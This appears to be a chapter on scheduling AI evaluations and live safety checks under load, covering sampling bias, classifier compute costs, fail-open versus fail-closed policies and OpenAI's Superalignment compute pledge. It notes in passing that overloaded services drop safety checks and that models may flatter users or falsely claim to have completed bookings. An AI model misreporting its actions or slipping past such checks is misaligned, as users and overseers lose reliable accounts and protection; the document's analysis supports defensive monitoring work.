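### Tests that can wait and tests that can't

Replays and regression tests (which check that a new version hasn't broken something that used to work) should have low priority, at Google's SHEDDABLE_PLUS level or in a batch tier, because they use stored prompts that will still be available tomorrow. However, repeated postponements could leave the tests unfinished when the release date arrives. A team can avoid this by making the release wait for the tests, or by raising their priority as the date approaches.

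Tests for faults that appear only under heavy load can't run at night, when traffic is low, so they need a small amount of capacity reserved for them during busy hours.

Often only part of an evaluation has to happen at the peak. To find out how often the live model misleads people at busy times, the service can save a random sample of the model's answers during the peak and have a grader read them overnight. Saving an answer takes very little computing, although the company still has to respect users' privacy choices. The grader can run at the lowest priority without biasing the sample, as long as it eventually reads every saved answer.

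### How low priority hides failures

Suppose a service receives 40% of its requests at peak times and fails on 3% of them, while it fails on 1% of the rest. The true failure rate is

0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%

Now suppose the team evaluates requests as they arrive, at the lowest priority. It gets through all of the off-peak requests but only a tenth of the peak ones. The sample then contains 4 peak requests for every 60 others, and the measured rate is

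(4 × 3% + 60 × 1%) / 64 = 1.1%

The team has missed more than a third of the failures, and a longer test will give the same result. A version tested in a busy week may also look worse than an equally good one tested in a quiet week.

The team can correct this with the kind of weighting described earlier for untreated patients. If πᵢ is the chance that request i enters the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

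Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Each peak request now counts ten times and the others once, which restores the rate of 1.8%. However, the result depends heavily on a few requests. If the team evaluated 6,400 of 10,000 requests, the weighted estimate would be only about as precise as one from 1,400 requests sampled evenly.

As with the patients, weighting fails when some requests have no chance of being evaluated. Suppose the 40% of requests that arrive at peak times are made up of 35% of all requests from ordinary busy times, with a 2% failure rate, and 5% from extreme surges, with a 10% failure rate. The peak average is still 3%. But if the service drops all evaluation during the surges, every peak result comes from the ordinary busy times. Weighting then gives 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.4%, and the team can't tell from the data that this figure is too low.

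Weighting also fails when the chance of being evaluated depends on something the team hasn't recorded. For example, an overloaded server may be more likely to drop evaluations of long conversations. If long conversations also fail more often, giving every peak request the same weight leaves the results biased. Replaying peak requests at night doesn't solve the problem either, because it recovers the prompts but not the load the system was under.

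The failure rates in this example are invented. There is only weak evidence that language models give worse answers at busy times, apart from particular faults such as slow replies that make agents run out of time. But a team that evaluates only at quiet times can't find out whether its own service has such a fault. Reserving capacity to evaluate even 1% of requests at all times, including during surges, would give every request some chance of being evaluated. If evaluating a request takes as much computing as answering it, this would add about 1% to the load.

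### Safety checks on live answers

A safety check on a live answer should have the same priority as the user's request for that answer. If it ranked lower, an overloaded service would drop the checks first and keep sending answers, so protection would be weakest when the most people were using the service. Google's rule that a request passes its priority to the requests it triggers would prevent this by giving the check the same priority as the user's request.

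The company also has to count the check as part of the compute needed for each answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a system checking both prompts and answers added 23.7% to the compute used. A service that could handle 1,000 requests a second without the system could handle about 810 with it. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that added only about 1%. Its first stage uses little compute to screen all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more.

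The compute needed for a two-stage check depends on what people ask. Suppose the first stage uses 0.5% as much compute as producing an answer, the second uses 25%, and the first sends 2% of exchanges to the second. On average, checking then uses 1% as much compute as answering. If news of a dangerous disease raises the share sent to the second stage to 20%, that figure rises to 5.5%. A company that planned for the average would run short of checking capacity just when many people were asking about a dangerous subject.

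These checks cover a narrow range of harms, since Anthropic designed them mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its automated test of the 2025 version, the share of attempts that obtained forbidden help fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 version refused only 0.05% of that traffic. These results are good, but they come from the developer. Such checks would not detect a model flattering a user or falsely claiming to have moved a hotel booking.

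The service also needs a rule for when the check is unavailable. A system "fails closed" if it then refuses to answer, and "fails open" if it answers without the check. ModelLess fails closed in a different situation, when it can't safely pause a model. It sends that model no new requests until the problem is fixed.

The main argument for refusing requests that can't be checked is that some harms can't be undone. Reading the logs the next day won't take back instructions for a weapon or restore files that an agent deleted, whereas most people who are refused an answer can ask again later. Refusing also gives the company a strong reason to keep the check working, because every failure causes a visible outage.

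However, almost all the refused requests would be harmless, and some would be urgent. A failure of the check would also take down the whole service. If the model and the check are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, expected downtime doubles from about 43 to 86 minutes a month.

The earlier rule for holding back a suspicious update also applies to requests that can't be checked. If answering a request unchecked has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a harm that the check would have prevented, refusing is better only if that harm is at least about a million times as bad as a needless refusal. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude reply, so a single policy of answering or refusing is unlikely to suit every check.

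A company can also choose something between answering everything and answering nothing. If only the second stage is down, the service can still send the answers that the first stage clears and refuse the rest. If both stages are down, it can switch to a less capable model, much as Google serves simpler results when it is overloaded. An agent can pause before its next irreversible action, since most hotel bookings, for example, can be delayed by a few minutes.

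### Strict priority or reserved capacity

Under strict priority, evaluations get only the capacity that users leave free. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, its users need 700 on average, and its evaluations need 100. The 300 leftover chips are more than enough. If average user demand grows to 950, only 50 chips are left. The company then does half the evaluation work it needs, though nobody decided to cut it, and the backlog grows by 50 chip-days every day.

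Reserving 100 chips for evaluation prevents this but leaves only 900 for users, so the service may turn people away at the peak while reserved chips sit idle. Mendiratta and colleagues considered separate clusters for Netflix's two kinds of request, but these would have cost more and needed more maintenance. Valve's tests show a similar drawback on a smaller scale. When Liu and colleagues gave deferrable work a fixed share of each chip's memory, 9% to 100% less of it got done in the four workloads whose memory use varied most.

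A compromise is to reserve a minimum and share the rest. In ModelLess, a training job can declare a minimum number of model copies that no other work may take, and a maximum it may reach when chips are free. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested this part of the system from end to end. An evaluation team could use the same arrangement and lend its unused chips to users, but it has to keep at least enough for the peak sample. Otherwise, the bias against busy times returns.

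Reservations may also add up to more capacity than exists. In an example from Google, a service with 10,000 processors lets four large customers use up to 13,000 in total, because they are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time. This works well for ordinary traffic, but evaluations would run short of capacity if every team needed its share in the week before a major release.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

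The best-known reservation of computing power for safety work was a public promise rather than a scheduler setting. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem.

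Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. That August, Sam Altman said OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

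The wording makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it promised 20 of them over four years. It could have provided five units a year or left most of them until the fourth year. The amount was fixed while the company was growing, so if capacity rose tenfold, 20 units would be only 2% of the new total. Altman's later version seems to refer to current resources, which would make it a larger promise, but it covers all safety work. Depending on what OpenAI counts, that could include the live checks and release tests it would have to run anyway.

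The Superalignment team is one case, and the claim that it received too little computing capacity rests mostly on anonymous sources and a departing leader. The team was also doing research rather than testing a live service. Still, it had to ask for chips from people who could refuse and who also had products to run, and an evaluation team with reserved capacity could face the same problem. A scheduler that enforces a minimum share removes the need to ask each time, although the company's leaders can still change the setting. If the company published the share each quarter and stated clearly what it is a share of, outsiders could at least see when the leaders had changed it.
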